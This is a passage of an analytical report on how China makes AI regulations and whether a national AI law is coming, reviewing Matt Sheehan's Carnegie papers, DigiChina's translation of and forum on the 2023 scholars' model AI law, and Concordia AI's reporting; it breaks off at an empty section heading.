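# English-language analyses of how China makes AI law: Carnegie, DigiChina and Concordia AI

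## How China makes AI rules, and what it has said about a national AI law

China regulates artificial intelligence (AI) mainly through binding rules that each cover one use of the technology, such as recommendation algorithms, deepfakes or chatbots. It has no general AI law. The government announced in June 2023 that it was preparing one, but it had not published a draft by early December 2026. People who follow the subject in English rely heavily on a handful of analysts to learn how China makes these rules and whether a national AI law is coming.

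Matt Sheehan, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington, has written a series of papers on the origins of China's AI regulations. DigiChina, a project at Stanford University, translates Chinese technology policy documents and publishes comments on them by invited specialists. Concordia AI produces reports and a newsletter on AI safety and governance in China. The label "Western" suits the first two but fits Concordia AI badly. In *AI Policy in China*, a talk given on the organisation's behalf, Kwan Yee Ng (2024) introduced it as a social enterprise from Beijing. Concordia AI has also contributed to DigiChina's work by organising the translation that became *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023), the English text of an unofficial draft law by Chinese scholars.

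### The ranks of rules

Chinese rules are ranked, and a rule's rank limits what it can do. Laws rank just below the constitution. The National People's Congress (NPC), the national legislature, meets in full once a year, so its Standing Committee, which meets roughly every two months, passes most laws. Administrative regulations rank below laws, and the State Council, China's cabinet, issues them on its own authority. Departmental rules, issued by ministries and agencies, rank below those and contain most of the binding text written specifically for AI. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet content regulator, has led the work on these AI rules.

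Technical standards are not legislation, and many are formally voluntary, but they can be close to mandatory in practice. In April 2025, China issued three "recommended" national standards on the security of generative AI. Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China (2025), described them as de facto requirements because providers must submit keyword libraries and test datasets when they register their algorithms with the government.

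Some of China's higher-ranking laws already apply to AI. Zhi Zhenfeng, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, reviewed the existing rules in a July 2026 interview with Legal Daily, *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置*. The Civil Code and the Criminal Law apply generally, including to AI. The Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law govern much of what AI companies do with data, and the legislature has added provisions on AI to the Cybersecurity Law. Departmental rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI address particular problems as they come up.

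A national law would partly add legal power that ministries lack. Under China's Legislation Law, a ministry cannot use a departmental rule to impose new duties on people unless a law or a State Council instrument gives it a basis for doing so. Under the Administrative Licensing Law, it cannot use such a rule to create a new permit requirement. The CAC therefore could not, by itself, require companies to obtain a licence before training or releasing certain models. Zhi wants algorithm filing, transparency duties and security assessments moved in due course from departmental rules to higher-ranking legal instruments, to give them more authority and effect.

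Zhi is sympathetic to China's existing approach and defends it, rather than concluding that the legislature should hurry. In his account, China has chosen to write "small, fast, nimble" rules first and a unified law once conditions are ripe. He argues that narrow rules have worked well enough on the problems they addressed, while a general law could end up as a set of empty principles because AI is used in such different ways. He expects court cases and local experiments to supply material for a better law later. He thinks the right moment depends on how well lawmakers understand the technology, its uses in industry and the rules already in force, but he does not explain how to tell when China has met any of these three conditions.

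### From plan to vote

Most bills begin in a ministry. Each year the State Council publishes a legislative plan covering its own regulations and the bills it intends to submit to the Standing Committee. *国务院办公厅关于印发《国务院2025年度立法工作计划》的通知* (2025), the State Council circular carrying that year's plan, describes the process. The drafting ministry studies the problem, consults, and negotiates with every other ministry whose duties the bill affects. If the bill shifts powers between ministries, or creates permits, spending or tax breaks, the offices responsible for those matters must consent. The Ministry of Justice then reviews the text and tries to settle disputes. It can return a poor draft, and it can organise the drafting itself when the Communist Party leadership treats a project as urgent.

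A general AI law would be awkward to take through this stage because several agencies work on AI, and each would presumably want a say in the draft. AI Safety in China reported that the foreign ministry brought officials from the planning agency, the science ministry, the industry ministry and the CAC to China's first AI dialogue with the United Kingdom in May 2025.

The Standing Committee has its own five-year and yearly plans. The five-year plan covers the committee's term, and the current term runs to 2028. According to NPC Observer (2023), a website that tracks the legislature, this plan needs approval from the party's central leadership and sorts projects into three categories in descending order of priority or readiness, with 79 in the first and 51 in the second. The Council of Chairpersons, a small leadership group within the Standing Committee, provisionally approves the yearly plan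 in December and finalizes it in April. The yearly plan is usually published in May.

Once a bill reaches the Standing Committee, the Legislation Law normally requires three readings, each at a separate session. At the first, the sponsor explains the bill and members discuss it. The Standing Committee then normally publishes the text for at least 30 days of public comment. Members consider revised versions at the second and third readings and vote after the third. Two readings are enough if there is broad agreement, and one can be enough for a narrow or urgent bill. A majority of the full membership must approve the law, and the president then signs an order promulgating it.

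Much of the work between those steps falls to the Legislative Affairs Commission, the Standing Committee's professional staff. The commission does not vote, but it revises drafts between readings, and afterwards it explains laws and answers legal questions about them. The NPC Standing Committee's work plan for 2025, *全国人大常委会２０２５年度立法工作计划* (2025), provides for its working commissions, including this one, to lead the drafting of important bills and to get involved early when a ministry is the drafter. The commission also speaks publicly for the legislature on lawmaking. For example, China Daily's *Top legislature releases work plan for 2023* (2022) reports its spokesman presenting that year's programme to the press. A remark on AI from one of its officials therefore deserves attention, though it does not commit the Standing Committee.

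The yearly plan sorts bills into three groups, and readers need to know the difference between them to understand most news about the AI law. The NPC Standing Committee's *全国人大常委会２０２６年度立法工作计划* (2026) lists 15 bills for continued review, which have already had a reading, and 19 for first review. The Standing Committee expects to consider a text of each bill in these two groups that year. A bill listed for first review can become law the same year. The law against cross-border corruption was on the first-review list for 2026, and Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reported its adoption on 6 November.

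The remaining projects are preparatory. The plan calls for "the parties concerned" to carry out research and drafting, with review to be arranged 视情 (as circumstances allow). No text is expected that year, and the plan sets no deadline for one.

Some preparatory projects become law before long. The law on Antarctic activities and the revision of the Water Law were both preparatory projects in the 2025 plan, and the Standing Committee passed both at its November 2026 session. A telecommunications law, however, has been a preparatory project in the 2024, 2025 and 2026 plans. AI has been in the group for the same three years, so its place there is weak evidence either way about whether an AI law will pass soon. Each of these plans also lets the Standing Committee schedule a bill that isn't on the review lists if the party leadership's decisions call for it.

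### What the government has said since 2023

Accounts differ on whether an AI law was first announced in May or June 2023. The State Council (2023) released the circular with its legislative plan on 6 June. The May date may come from the signing of that circular, since these documents carry an earlier date than their release (ten days earlier in 2025). It may also come from the NPC Standing Committee's separate plan, which appeared on 29 May according to NPC Observer's *China’s National Legislature Releases 2023 Legislative Plan* (2023).

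The State Council's *《国务院2023年度立法工作计划》明确的立法项目及负责起草的单位* (2023), the list of projects attached to its legislative plan, includes a "draft AI law" (人工智能法草案) among 34 drafts that the State Council was "preparing to submit" (预备提请), and names no ministry to draft it. This wording was more cautious than that for 17 other bills, which were listed as due for submission to the Standing Committee, each with a named drafting ministry. Two days later, *Draft AI law to be reviewed by China's top legislature* (2023), in the state newspaper Global Times, made the much firmer claim that the draft would go to the legislature that year, which did not happen.

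On 9 May 2024 the State Council published its legislative plan, which again listed the draft AI law as a preparatory project, according to Geopolitechs (2024), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. The NPC Standing Committee's *全国人大常委会２０２４年度立法工作计划* (2024), published a day earlier, does not use the words "AI law" but refers to "legislative projects" on internet governance and "the healthy development of AI" (人工智能健康发展), also as preparatory work. That July Wang Hongyu, who headed the Legislative Affairs Commission's research office, gave a keynote speech on AI legislation at a conference in Beijing. By October, Ng was reporting that a senior NPC official had recently suggested a preference for flexible use of existing rules and for local trials over immediate national legislation.

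The State Council dropped the AI law from its 2025 legislative plan, which it made public on 14 May. The plan lists 16 bills for submission and another 25 in preparation, and still includes the broadcasting law. Its only reference to AI legislation is a call to "advance legislative work on the healthy development of AI", at the end of a paragraph about science, education and culture. The legislature had used a similar phrase the year before. AI Safety in China interpreted the change as a more measured approach rather than an abandonment. The omission is not quite conclusive, because the published circular carries a note that the text has been abridged. Two days before the plan's release, a government white paper on national security had called for faster legislation on AI. The NPC Standing Committee kept AI among its preparatory projects, this time beside online lawbreaking.

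Officials said more about a national AI law in 2026, though at first they spoke only of research. In March the Standing Committee promised in its annual report to "strengthen research" on AI legislation, according to the summary in China Daily's *Top legislature supports reform, development through quality legislation* (2026). Xu Anbiao, a member of the Standing Committee, told Global Times (2026) that legislating on AI was a difficult problem worldwide and that China had to balance regulating the technology with safeguarding it.

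Both plans for the year came out on 11 May. The State Council's language was the strongest since 2023. Legal Daily quoted it as promising to "accelerate comprehensive legislation for the healthy development of AI" (加快推进人工智能健康发展综合性立法). A second clause promised faster work on laws and rules for AI's main uses and for elements such as data, computing power and algorithms. Since that clause covers the narrow rules, "comprehensive" in the first presumably means legislation that would apply to AI as a whole. But the State Council did not bring back the phrase "draft AI law".

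The legislature's plan had barely changed. The NPC Standing Committee again mentioned the healthy development of AI at the end of its list of preparatory projects, this time next to online violence. The committee plans to review these projects as circumstances allow.

The two documents do not necessarily contradict each other, because the State Council was describing what its ministries should work on, while the Standing Committee was listing the bills it expected to receive. A ministry can be drafting a law long before the legislature has a bill to schedule. Together, the plans suggest that the government wanted the work to speed up and that the legislature was not counting on a bill in 2026. At a press conference that same month, Wu Zeng, a vice minister of justice, spoke of speeding up both the study and the advancement of comprehensive AI legislation, according to Huanqiu's *我国将加快研究推进人工智能健康发展综合性立法、低空经济立法等*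 (2026). His mention of study suggests that the text was not yet finished.

Since the summer, the most pointed statements have come from the planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission. On 31 July its spokesman, Jiang Yi, said it would speed up the legislative process for the "AI law" (人工智能法), according to TMTPost's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程*. The State Council had left that title out of its plan the year before. On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, a deputy head of the agency's department for innovation and high technology, told a press conference that China would sum up its experience of governing AI and accelerate "foundational, comprehensive" legislation (基础性综合性立法). Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) gives the aim as building the "four beams and eight pillars" of a legal system for AI, a stock phrase for the load-bearing frame of a house. Work would also continue on narrower legislation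 for data, computing power, algorithms and key uses, along with safety standards and ethical norms for the whole life cycle of AI.

The word "foundational" was not in the May plan, and it suggests a framework statute that the narrower rules would be based on. Reports of the two statements do not give a date for a draft or name the ministry writing it. The Standing Committee ended its session three days after Wang spoke. It ratified an agreement to set up a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, but Xinhua did not list an AI bill among the laws passed.

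## Matt Sheehan's Carnegie papers on where the regulations come from

While the national law was being prepared, the CAC and other agencies kept issuing narrow rules. Sheehan's papers examine why those rules contain what they do. Their contents can look odd to outsiders. For example, China's first binding regulation on algorithms requires companies to spread "positive energy", forbids some kinds of price discrimination and protects the pay and rest of delivery workers.

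Sheehan called his approach "reverse engineering" in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023). He starts from a finished regulation, splits it into its terms, concepts and requirements, and traces each back to the people and events it came from. The 2023 paper is mostly an overview. The detailed tracing is in his *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (2024), which covers the first two regulations. If a phrase is distinctive enough, Sheehan can find when Chinese state media began using it and what they were complaining about at the time. He also draws on a technical committee's slides, the user manual of a government database and his conversations with people who advised the drafters.

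Sheehan's method starts with text that survived into the regulations, so it finds the ideas that officials adopted and tends to miss the ones they dropped. It can show that a magazine article led to a provision, but not how many similar articles had no effect. The method is therefore better at explaining rules than at predicting them, although Sheehan wanted it to do both.

### Three regulations and a shared registry

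The CAC and three other agencies signed the regulation on recommendation algorithms at the end of 2021. It covers the systems that choose what people see in news feeds, online shops and delivery apps. Platforms must manually adjust lists of trending topics to fit official priorities. Users gained the right to switch off personalised recommendations and to get an explanation when an algorithm significantly affects their interests.

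Regulators then signed the regulation on "deep synthesis" in November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It covers the use of AI to generate or alter text, images, audio and video. Users must register under their real names, and providers must conspicuously label content that might mislead the public.

The deep synthesis rules technically already applied to chatbots, but officials had written them with faked videos in mind, and the CAC decided that it needed new rules. Its April 2023 draft regulation on generative AI required providers to ensure the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of their training data. Sheehan called this a potentially impossible standard for models trained on text from millions of websites. The draft also required generated content to be "true and accurate", although nobody knew how to stop language models from generating false statements.

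All three regulations use the same algorithm registry. Providers must file an entry if their algorithm has "public opinion properties" or could mobilise people socially. The public version of an entry is short, but the CAC privately collects much more, including a list of training datasets and a security self-assessment.

The registry began as a disclosure system, and companies had ten working days after launch to file. With chatbots, regulators started to withhold acceptance until they were satisfied that a model was safe, though the regulation had not changed the procedure. In October 2023 a standards body proposed requiring that less than 4 percent of each training dataset be objectionable and that more than 90 percent of a model's answers to sensitive prompts be acceptable. The filing had become close to a licence. Since the CAC's rules cannot create a new permit requirement, a national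 law could give this practice a firmer legal basis.

Sheehan describes the three regulations as vertical because each covers a group of related applications, whereas a horizontal law, such as the European Union's AI Act, tries to cover the technology as a whole. He also calls China's approach iterative, because when a rule turns out to be inadequate, regulators issue another one and reuse the tools they already have. This is hard on companies, some of which had to make more than five filings for a single app, but it also gives officials practice. At an early meeting about the registry, ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, had to explain its algorithms to the CAC in metaphors.

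### The policy funnel

Sheehan sorts the influences on these rules into a "policy funnel" with four layers. The top layer is real-world roots, meaning the problems caused by a new technology or business model and the economic and political conditions that limit what officials can do about them. The second is Xi Jinping's views and Communist Party ideology, which shape how officials understand the problem. In the third, the "world of ideas", scholars, journalists, think tanks and corporate lobbyists argue over solutions. In the fourth, the party and state bureaucracies turn some of these solutions into binding text. Ideas can also move back up the funnel. Sheehan places most of the work on AI rules in the lower two layers.

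The news app Toutiao illustrates the upper layers of Sheehan's policy funnel. By 2016 it was the most popular news app in China, and an algorithm chose its stories. That December the founder of ByteDance, which owns the app, told a business magazine that Toutiao did not need an editor-in-chief and should not push values on its users. The People's Daily, the party's main newspaper, soon published an editorial arguing that an age of algorithms needed editors-in-chief even more. In September 2017 its website attacked recommendation algorithms on three consecutive days, and the following April the CAC ordered app stores to block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks. As Sheehan tells it, the party had always been able to hold a person responsible for featuring a story, but it could not do so when an algorithm made the choice.

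The regulation came more than three years later, after much work in the lower layers. In early 2019 the CAC had an industry alliance set up a technical committee on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, where companies and academics could try out possible standards. The CAC has limited expertise of its own in the technical and legal details of AI. More than a hundred outside experts may advise on a single regulation, and some of them draft parts of it. A draft usually goes around the CAC's own bureaus, then to other ministries, the public, and the ministries again. Agencies that sign the final version can add their own concerns. For example, the ban on using algorithms for monopolistic practices appeared only after the market regulator, which enforces antitrust law, joined as a signatory.

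Sheehan uses this history to dispute the common belief that Xi makes every important decision. Xi did intervene personally in some matters, such as the strict Covid lockdowns and the cancelled share offering of the financial company Ant Group. On AI, he set broad goals, saying in a 2018 speech that the technology must be safe, reliable and controllable, and left the details to others. Sheehan points out that state media have not given Xi the credit for directing the AI regulations that they often give him for other policies, and that many provisions can be traced to the work of academics and think tanks. The rules also lack the uncompromising character of policies that Xi has taken over.

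This evidence is indirect and comes entirely from departmental rules, and Sheehan limits his claim to the rules issued "so far". A national law would be a bigger political decision, and the party leadership approves the legislature's five-year plan, so Xi's office could well be more involved in making one.

### How delivery workers got into an algorithm regulation

Article 20 of the recommendation rules requires companies that schedule work by algorithm to protect workers' pay and rest. This has little to do with online content, which the CAC usually regulates. Sheehan traces the provision to labour sociologists who had spent years surveying food delivery riders. Meituan and Ele.me controlled 98 percent of the delivery market, and their algorithms set riders' routes, deadlines and pay.

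In September 2020 the magazine Renwu published a long investigation, "Delivery Workers, Trapped in the System", which drew heavily on that research. It described riders who ran red lights to meet impossible deadlines, and some who died doing so. The article spread widely and caused an outcry. Ele.me responded by letting customers choose to wait five more minutes, and Meituan added eight minutes of flexible delivery time. Many commentators thought these changes were cosmetic, and state media joined in the criticism.

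The following summer, on 7 July 2021, the State Council called on platforms to improve the algorithms that assign orders and set pay. Later that month seven agencies told delivery companies to set deadlines with a "moderate algorithm" rather than the strictest one. In August the CAC published its draft regulation, which included protections for workers.

Advisers to the drafters told Sheehan that the article had caused the provision, which the dates alone would not prove. This is the best evidence in either paper of influence from outside government. The provision had some effect. An engineering manager at one of the platforms told Sheehan in 2022 that changing the delivery algorithm had become a top priority, and Meituan claims in its registry entry that its system calculates four delivery times and uses the longest. Riders' working conditions apparently remained gruelling. Public anger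 could change the rules, but the authorities did not let the workers organise to change them, and police often detained the leaders of delivery strikes.

### From "deepfakes" to "deep synthesis"

Officials first worried about deepfakes (深度伪造). In February 2019, a video that swapped one actress's face for another's went viral in China. Within two months, legislators added a ban on faking people's likenesses to the draft civil code. That August, the face-swapping app Zao shot up the download charts, and in November the CAC and two other agencies hastily issued rules requiring labels on faked video and audio.

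Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat and large film and games businesses, had reason to fear that regulators would go too far. In May 2020 its in-house think tank published a report on AI-generated content. The think tank dismissed "deepfake" as an unscientific label that stigmatised a useful technology, and proposed "deep synthesis" (深度合成) instead. It described uses in entertainment, education and healthcare, and conceded that some regulation might be necessary but warned against rushing into it.

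According to Sheehan, Chinese state media had never used the term "deep synthesis" before Tencent's report. The party's Central Committee still wrote "deepfakes" when it called for regulation in December 2020. The draft that the CAC published in January 2022 had "deep synthesis" in its title and no longer used "deepfakes."

Sheehan could not establish how the term reached the drafters. Tencent's lobbyists may have pressed for it, or officials may have picked it up from other people's writing. His evidence for Tencent's influence is therefore the timing and the novelty of the phrase, which is weaker than his evidence in the case of the delivery workers. The outcome also partly worked against Tencent, because regulators adopted the broad definition along with the friendlier name, and the regulation came to cover generated text and image enhancement as well as face swaps. Sheehan allows that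 regulators might have made it this broad anyway.

### How much the rules bind

Sheehan argues that China's AI regulations matter because they change how Chinese firms build their products, including the ones they export, and direct research towards ways of complying. Some foreign commentators argue that the rules are meaningless because the party can disregard them. Sheehan accepts that the premise has some truth in it, but thinks the conclusion ignores the rules' effects on companies. In the 2024 paper, he writes that the rules give citizens meaningful protection from Chinese companies, but not from the party-state.

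Angela Zhang, a law professor then at the University of Hong Kong, doubts that the regulations restrain business much. In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), she argues that China is strict about information control and deliberately lenient towards the AI industry in most other respects. In her account, the generative AI regulation mainly signals to investors, officials and judges that the government wants the industry to grow. The state funds AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products, so it has little reason to hold them back.

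Zhang's main evidence is a comparison of the April 2023 draft with the final text. The final rules apply only to services offered to the public, which leaves out research and tools for use inside companies. The duty to guarantee accurate content became a duty to take suitable measures. The draft had given companies three months to retrain a model that produced illegal content, and the final text dropped that deadline. She also looks at enforcement. Eleven firms received approval about two weeks after the rules took effect in August 2023, and more than 40 models and applications had been approved by January 2024. When she wrote, the authorities had not used any of the AI rules to hold a Chinese AI company accountable for an AI-related infringement.

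Sheehan (2026) later describes the same regulation very differently in *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, where he calls China's AI rules the most extensive and burdensome in the world over the past four years. Before releasing a model, companies must ask it thousands of questions on sensitive subjects, and it must answer at least 90 percent "correctly". Some firms waited several months for approval, while others gave up on generative AI and moved into industrial applications.

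The two accounts conflict less than they appear to, because most of the burden Sheehan describes comes from political censorship, where Zhang agrees that the state is strict. She argues that it is lenient on matters such as copyright, privacy and liability for harm, and for 2023 her argument is persuasive. But the delays suggest that she understated the burden of getting approval, at least for companies less prominent than the ones she had in mind.

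The CAC and four other agencies issued rules on AI companions on 10 April 2026. Censorship alone cannot explain these rules, because they deal with emotional dependence and self-harm. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) compares the draft and final versions. The draft could have applied to almost any chatbot, while the final rules cover only services that provide "continuous emotional interaction" and exempt tutoring and productivity tools. The draft required a human to take over the conversation when a user raised suicide or self-harm. The final version instead requires the company to take "necessary intervention measures" and contact a guardian or emergency contact.

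Zhang would expect this softening, but the agencies made the rules tougher for children. They banned virtual partners and virtual family members for minors, and required parental consent for users under 14. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent removed or restructured companion features before the rules took effect on 15 July, according to FDD's *China Is Treating AI Companions as a National Security Risk* (2026). These changes are hard to reconcile with the view that Chinese AI rules serve mostly as signals and protect nobody.

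### How the forecasts turned out

Sheehan made several predictions in his 2023 paper that can now be checked. He correctly predicted that China would keep issuing narrow rules. It has since added regulations on labelling AI-generated content, AI companions and ethics review, among others.

His judgement that companies would struggle to meet the draft generative AI rules also holds up, since the regulators had evidently reached a similar view. The final text has the same date as his paper, 10 July 2023, but came out just after it, and Carnegie added a note saying that the new version was "significantly less restrictive".

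Sheehan was less certain that the CAC would keep its lead, which he thought might weaken as regulation moved away from online content. The signatures on the main rules provide a rough check on whether it has.

| Rules | Issued | First signatory | Other signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | December 2021 | CAC | Industry ministry, public security ministry, market regulator |
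| Deep synthesis | November 2022 | CAC | Industry ministry, public security ministry |
| Generative AI | July 2023 | CAC | Planning agency, education ministry, science ministry, industry ministry, public security ministry, broadcasting regulator |
| AI companions | April 2026 | CAC | Planning agency, industry ministry, public security ministry, market regulator |
| AI ethics review | April 2026 | Industry ministry | Nine other bodies |

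The CAC still leads on chatbots and AI companions, but it now issues those rules jointly with the planning agency. It does not lead on ethics review. The ethics review measures require universities, research institutes and companies to set up committees that review AI projects before they start, with a further expert review for some high-risk work. Concordia AI gives the date of issue as 2 April. The law firm Latham & Watkins gives 20 March, which may be when the agencies signed the measures.

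The prediction was partly right, but Sheehan did not quite foresee who would benefit. He expected the science ministry to gain influence if regulators turned to AI research, because it had written the early ethics principles. He expected the industry ministry to gain influence over industrial and commercial uses. But the industry ministry issued the rules on research ethics. The planning agency, which the 2023 paper does not count among the main bodies, has made the most pointed recent statements about a national law.

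Sheehan's forecast for that law was too early. He expected the narrow rules to lead to a "capstone", a broad statute that would build on them, as had happened with the internet, which ministries governed through narrow regulations for years before China's Cybersecurity Law of 2017. The State Council had also just announced that it was preparing an AI law. He wrote that a draft could appear in late 2023 or 2024, followed by six to eighteen months of revision. Even on his slowest schedule, the text would have been finished by mid-2026, but no draft was public by early December. In 2024, Zhang wrote more cautiously that drafting and consultation "could still be years away".

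The funnel was little help with this question. It is based entirely on cases of departmental rules, which the CAC could finish with a few co-signatories, whereas a law has to pass through the State Council and the legislature. The model also describes where provisions come from, with no obvious way to predict when officials will think a statute is worth the effort.

### What Carnegie has revised since

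*China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, a 2025 Carnegie paper by Sheehan and his colleague Scott Singer, offers an explanation for the delay. It argues that Chinese AI policy moves in cycles, with leaders tightening control when they feel technologically strong and loosening it to encourage growth when they feel weak. The paper divides the years since 2017 into a permissive period until early 2020, a crackdown until late 2022 and a catch-up period until early 2025. ChatGPT set off the catch-up period by showing how far Chinese companies had fallen behind, when the economy was also in trouble. Scholars and companies, including Baidu, pressed for softer generative AI rules, and the government put off the national law. The number of generative AI services filed with the CAC rose from 64 in 2023 to 238 in 2024.

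This brings Carnegie closer to Zhang, who has described a similar pattern of lax regulation, sudden strictness and renewed laxity, according to The Decoder's *China's lax AI regulation is a strategic move to bolster domestic tech*. It also explains why rules are stricter at some times than at others, which the funnel did not. But technological confidence and economic growth, which had risen and fallen together, diverged in 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled the best American ones while the economy stayed weak. The Carnegie paper calls this a crossroads and does not predict which way policy will go. The companion rules would be consistent with either direction, since they are stricter in some places and softer in others.

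In a second revision, Singer and Sheehan (2026) argue in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* that technical standards now settle much of the detail after a regulation is written. The first two AI regulations hardly depended on standards. The generative AI rules needed a separate document to explain how companies should test their models, and the labelling rules took effect on the same day in 2025 as a national standard for the labels. For the companion rules, the CAC's standards committee asked for proposals while the regulation was still a draft. Committee member Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar, suggested three signs of an "emotional interaction", any two of which would bring a conversation under the rules.

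Singer and Sheehan also doubted that the CAC would apply such strict requirements to every chatbot, and the final text about six weeks later showed they were right. Carnegie's method seems to work best this close to a final text, when a draft exists and the regulator in charge is known.

Sheehan's view of the national law has shifted too. In 2023 he presented the narrow rules as groundwork for a comprehensive law. In June 2026 he wrote that China had issued them "instead of" one, and cited the official slogan "small, fast, flexible". Five months later, the planning agency promised "foundational, comprehensive" legislation, which fits his earlier view better.

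Sheehan had planned a third paper, on the debates that shaped the generative AI regulation, but it does not seem to have appeared. The *About Matt* page on his website lists the 2024 paper and several later pieces among his selected work, but no third part, and his June 2026 essay links back only to the 2023 and 2025 papers. The 2025 paper discusses some of the debates in a few paragraphs. The debates produced the clearest retreat by Chinese regulators in any of the cases he studied, but they have not had the step-by-step treatment he gave to delivery riders and face swaps.

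## DigiChina's translation and forum on the first scholars' draft

Sheehan starts from finished regulations and works backwards. DigiChina usually publishes translations and specialists' comments while a text is new, often while it is still a draft. For example, its *How will China's Generative AI Regulations Shape the Future?* collected reactions to the April 2023 draft rules while the CAC was taking public comments. This is quicker than tracing a rule's history, and readers can check the opinions against the text. But each comment is only a few paragraphs long, and the contributors do not answer one another.

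DigiChina began informally, among people at think tanks, consultancies and universities who wanted to explain Chinese laws and official language to those who could not read them. It has published since 2017, and its main funder is the Ford Foundation. Graham Webster, a co-founder and now the editor-in-chief, brought it to Stanford in 2019 from New America, a Washington think tank. In the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Q&A with Graham Webster of the Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance*, he said that much of China's technology policy is public for anyone who reads Chinese, contrary to the common claim in Washington that it is all secret.

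DigiChina's main contribution on the national AI law came in August 2023, about two months after the State Council announced that it was preparing the law. A team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, led by the legal scholar Zhou Hui, released an unofficial "model law" as a reference for lawmakers. DigiChina published an English translation and a forum of five comments.

Concordia AI organised the translation, and Kwan Yee Ng and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI edited it. A note at the top of DigiChina's *Translation* (2023) says that DigiChina did not edit it for accuracy. The Chinese original follows the English, so readers can check it for a paragraph of Article 64, on cancelling a company's filing, that the English omits. The word 安全 (anquan) can mean either "safety" or "security". The translators chose "security" for matters such as data protection and social stability, and "safety"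 where the subject seemed closer to AI safety as scientists abroad understand it. Where both seemed to fit, they wrote "safety/security". The number of mentions of AI safety in the English text therefore depends partly on the translators' judgements.

### What the draft would have done

The draft centers on a "negative list" of AI products and services. A company would need a government permit before developing or offering anything on the list. For everything else, it would only have to file information with the authorities within ten working days of launch, much as the algorithm registry originally worked. Permits would cover research and development, which the generative AI rules issued a month earlier did not. The CAC cannot create such permits through its own rules, so the permit system would need a law or at least a State Council regulation.

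Permit applicants would have to be legal entities established in China, with a Chinese citizen in charge. They would need staff trained in quality control, safety and human supervision, as well as an ethics review system and an emergency plan. The regulator would check the paperwork within ten working days and normally decide within 45 days of accepting the application. A company would have to apply again if a technical improvement or a new group of users changed the risks. Working without a permit could cost it up to 4 percent of the previous year's revenue.

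The draft does not specify which products belong on the list, but Article 23 requires the regulator to consider how important the AI is to the economy and society, and how much harm would follow if someone attacked, altered, destroyed, stole or misused it. These criteria fit a hacked power grid better than a system that malfunctions and causes harm on its own.

A new National AI Office would draw up the list, issue the permits, write rules and investigate violations. Article 12 makes it responsible for developing AI as well as managing it. Other ministries would keep their existing responsibilities and cooperate with the office.

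Article 43 adds duties for developers of foundation models. The draft does not define the term, which usually means large models that others can adapt to many tasks. Developers would have to manage risks to national security, the public interest and the economic order, and stop serving customers who seriously broke the law. They would also have to set up an independent body, made up mainly of outsiders, to supervise their work, and publish a yearly social responsibility report. These duties would apply whether or not the model was on the negative list.

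Article 4 states a general principle that humans should always be able to supervise and control AI, but the concrete requirements apply only to AI on the negative list. Article 25 requires permit applicants to have technical measures to keep the AI "safe and controllable" and experts in human supervision. Article 50 requires providers of listed services to ensure that people can intervene or take over at any time while a system runs autonomously. Neither article would apply to a powerful foundation model that was not on the list.

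### Five readings of the same text

DigiChina's *Forum* (2023) appeared on 23 August. Its contributors broadly welcomed the attempt to regulate AI without stifling its development, but they disagreed about what the draft contained and doubted that parts of it would work.

Jason Zhou and the privacy lawyer Mingli Shi both thought the negative list's success would depend on its contents. Shi warned that a long or vague list could still hold back the technology. Johanna Costigan, a writer who is now DigiChina's editor-at-large, was more positive. She described the list as naming firms and services that were "off-limits", which would make it clear that everything else was allowed. Hunter Dorwart, then a lawyer at Bird & Bird and a contributor to the translation, pointed out that the draft does not list prohibited applications, only ones that need a licence. The draft's text supports Dorwart.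 The nearest thing to Costigan's description is Article 59, which would let the regulator list foreign organisations that harm China's interests and ban their AI activities in China.

Shi was also sceptical about the National AI Office. Chinese officials speak of "nine dragons governing water" when several agencies claim the same subject, and Shi saw this happen with privacy. The Personal Information Protection Law gave the CAC a coordinating role, but the market regulator, the industry ministry and the police all kept a share of the work. Shi argued that a new office would need explicit powers, and that the law would have to limit those of rival agencies. The draft sets out the office's powers fairly thoroughly but does very little to limit those of other agencies. Qiheng Chen raised the more basic problem that no one can define the office's jurisdiction before identifying which harms from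 AI existing laws cannot deal with.

Dorwart was mostly concerned about companies that would have to comply with all the rules at once. The draft divides the AI business into developers, providers and users, while the privacy law uses different roles, so two companies sharing a contract might struggle to work out who was liable. Filings and security assessments could also overlap. Chen liked the draft's division because the generative AI rules had lumped model developers together with the companies selling products built on their models. Under the draft, a developer would have to help those companies explain and assess the model, and could not refuse by citing trade secrets. Chen's main complaint was that the draft did not treat open-source developers separately, although many are researchers who could not afford ongoing compliance work.

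The forum's contributors differed most sharply on frontier risk, the possibility of severe harm from the most capable systems. Jason Zhou told DigiChina that the provisions on foundation models and human control were further evidence that Chinese and foreign experts were converging somewhat on this subject. Costigan praised the draft for nearly the opposite reason, its "immediacy". She contrasted the draft with the open letters on AI risk that Elon Musk and Sam Altman had signed that year, which she thought drew attention away from existing problems.

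Jason Zhou's case is stronger for Article 50 than for Article 43, because Article 50 plainly provides for autonomous systems that people may need to stop. The independent body and public report in Article 43 resemble a rule for large online platforms in the draft privacy law. The legal scholar Zhou Hanhua described that rule in DigiChina's *Top Scholar Zhou Hanhua Illuminates 15+ Years of History* (2021). Chen, too, saw foundation model companies as "gate-keepers". The drafters mention no specific catastrophe, and they may have worried about the power of big technology companies at least as much as about dangerous capabilities.

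### The precedent of the privacy law

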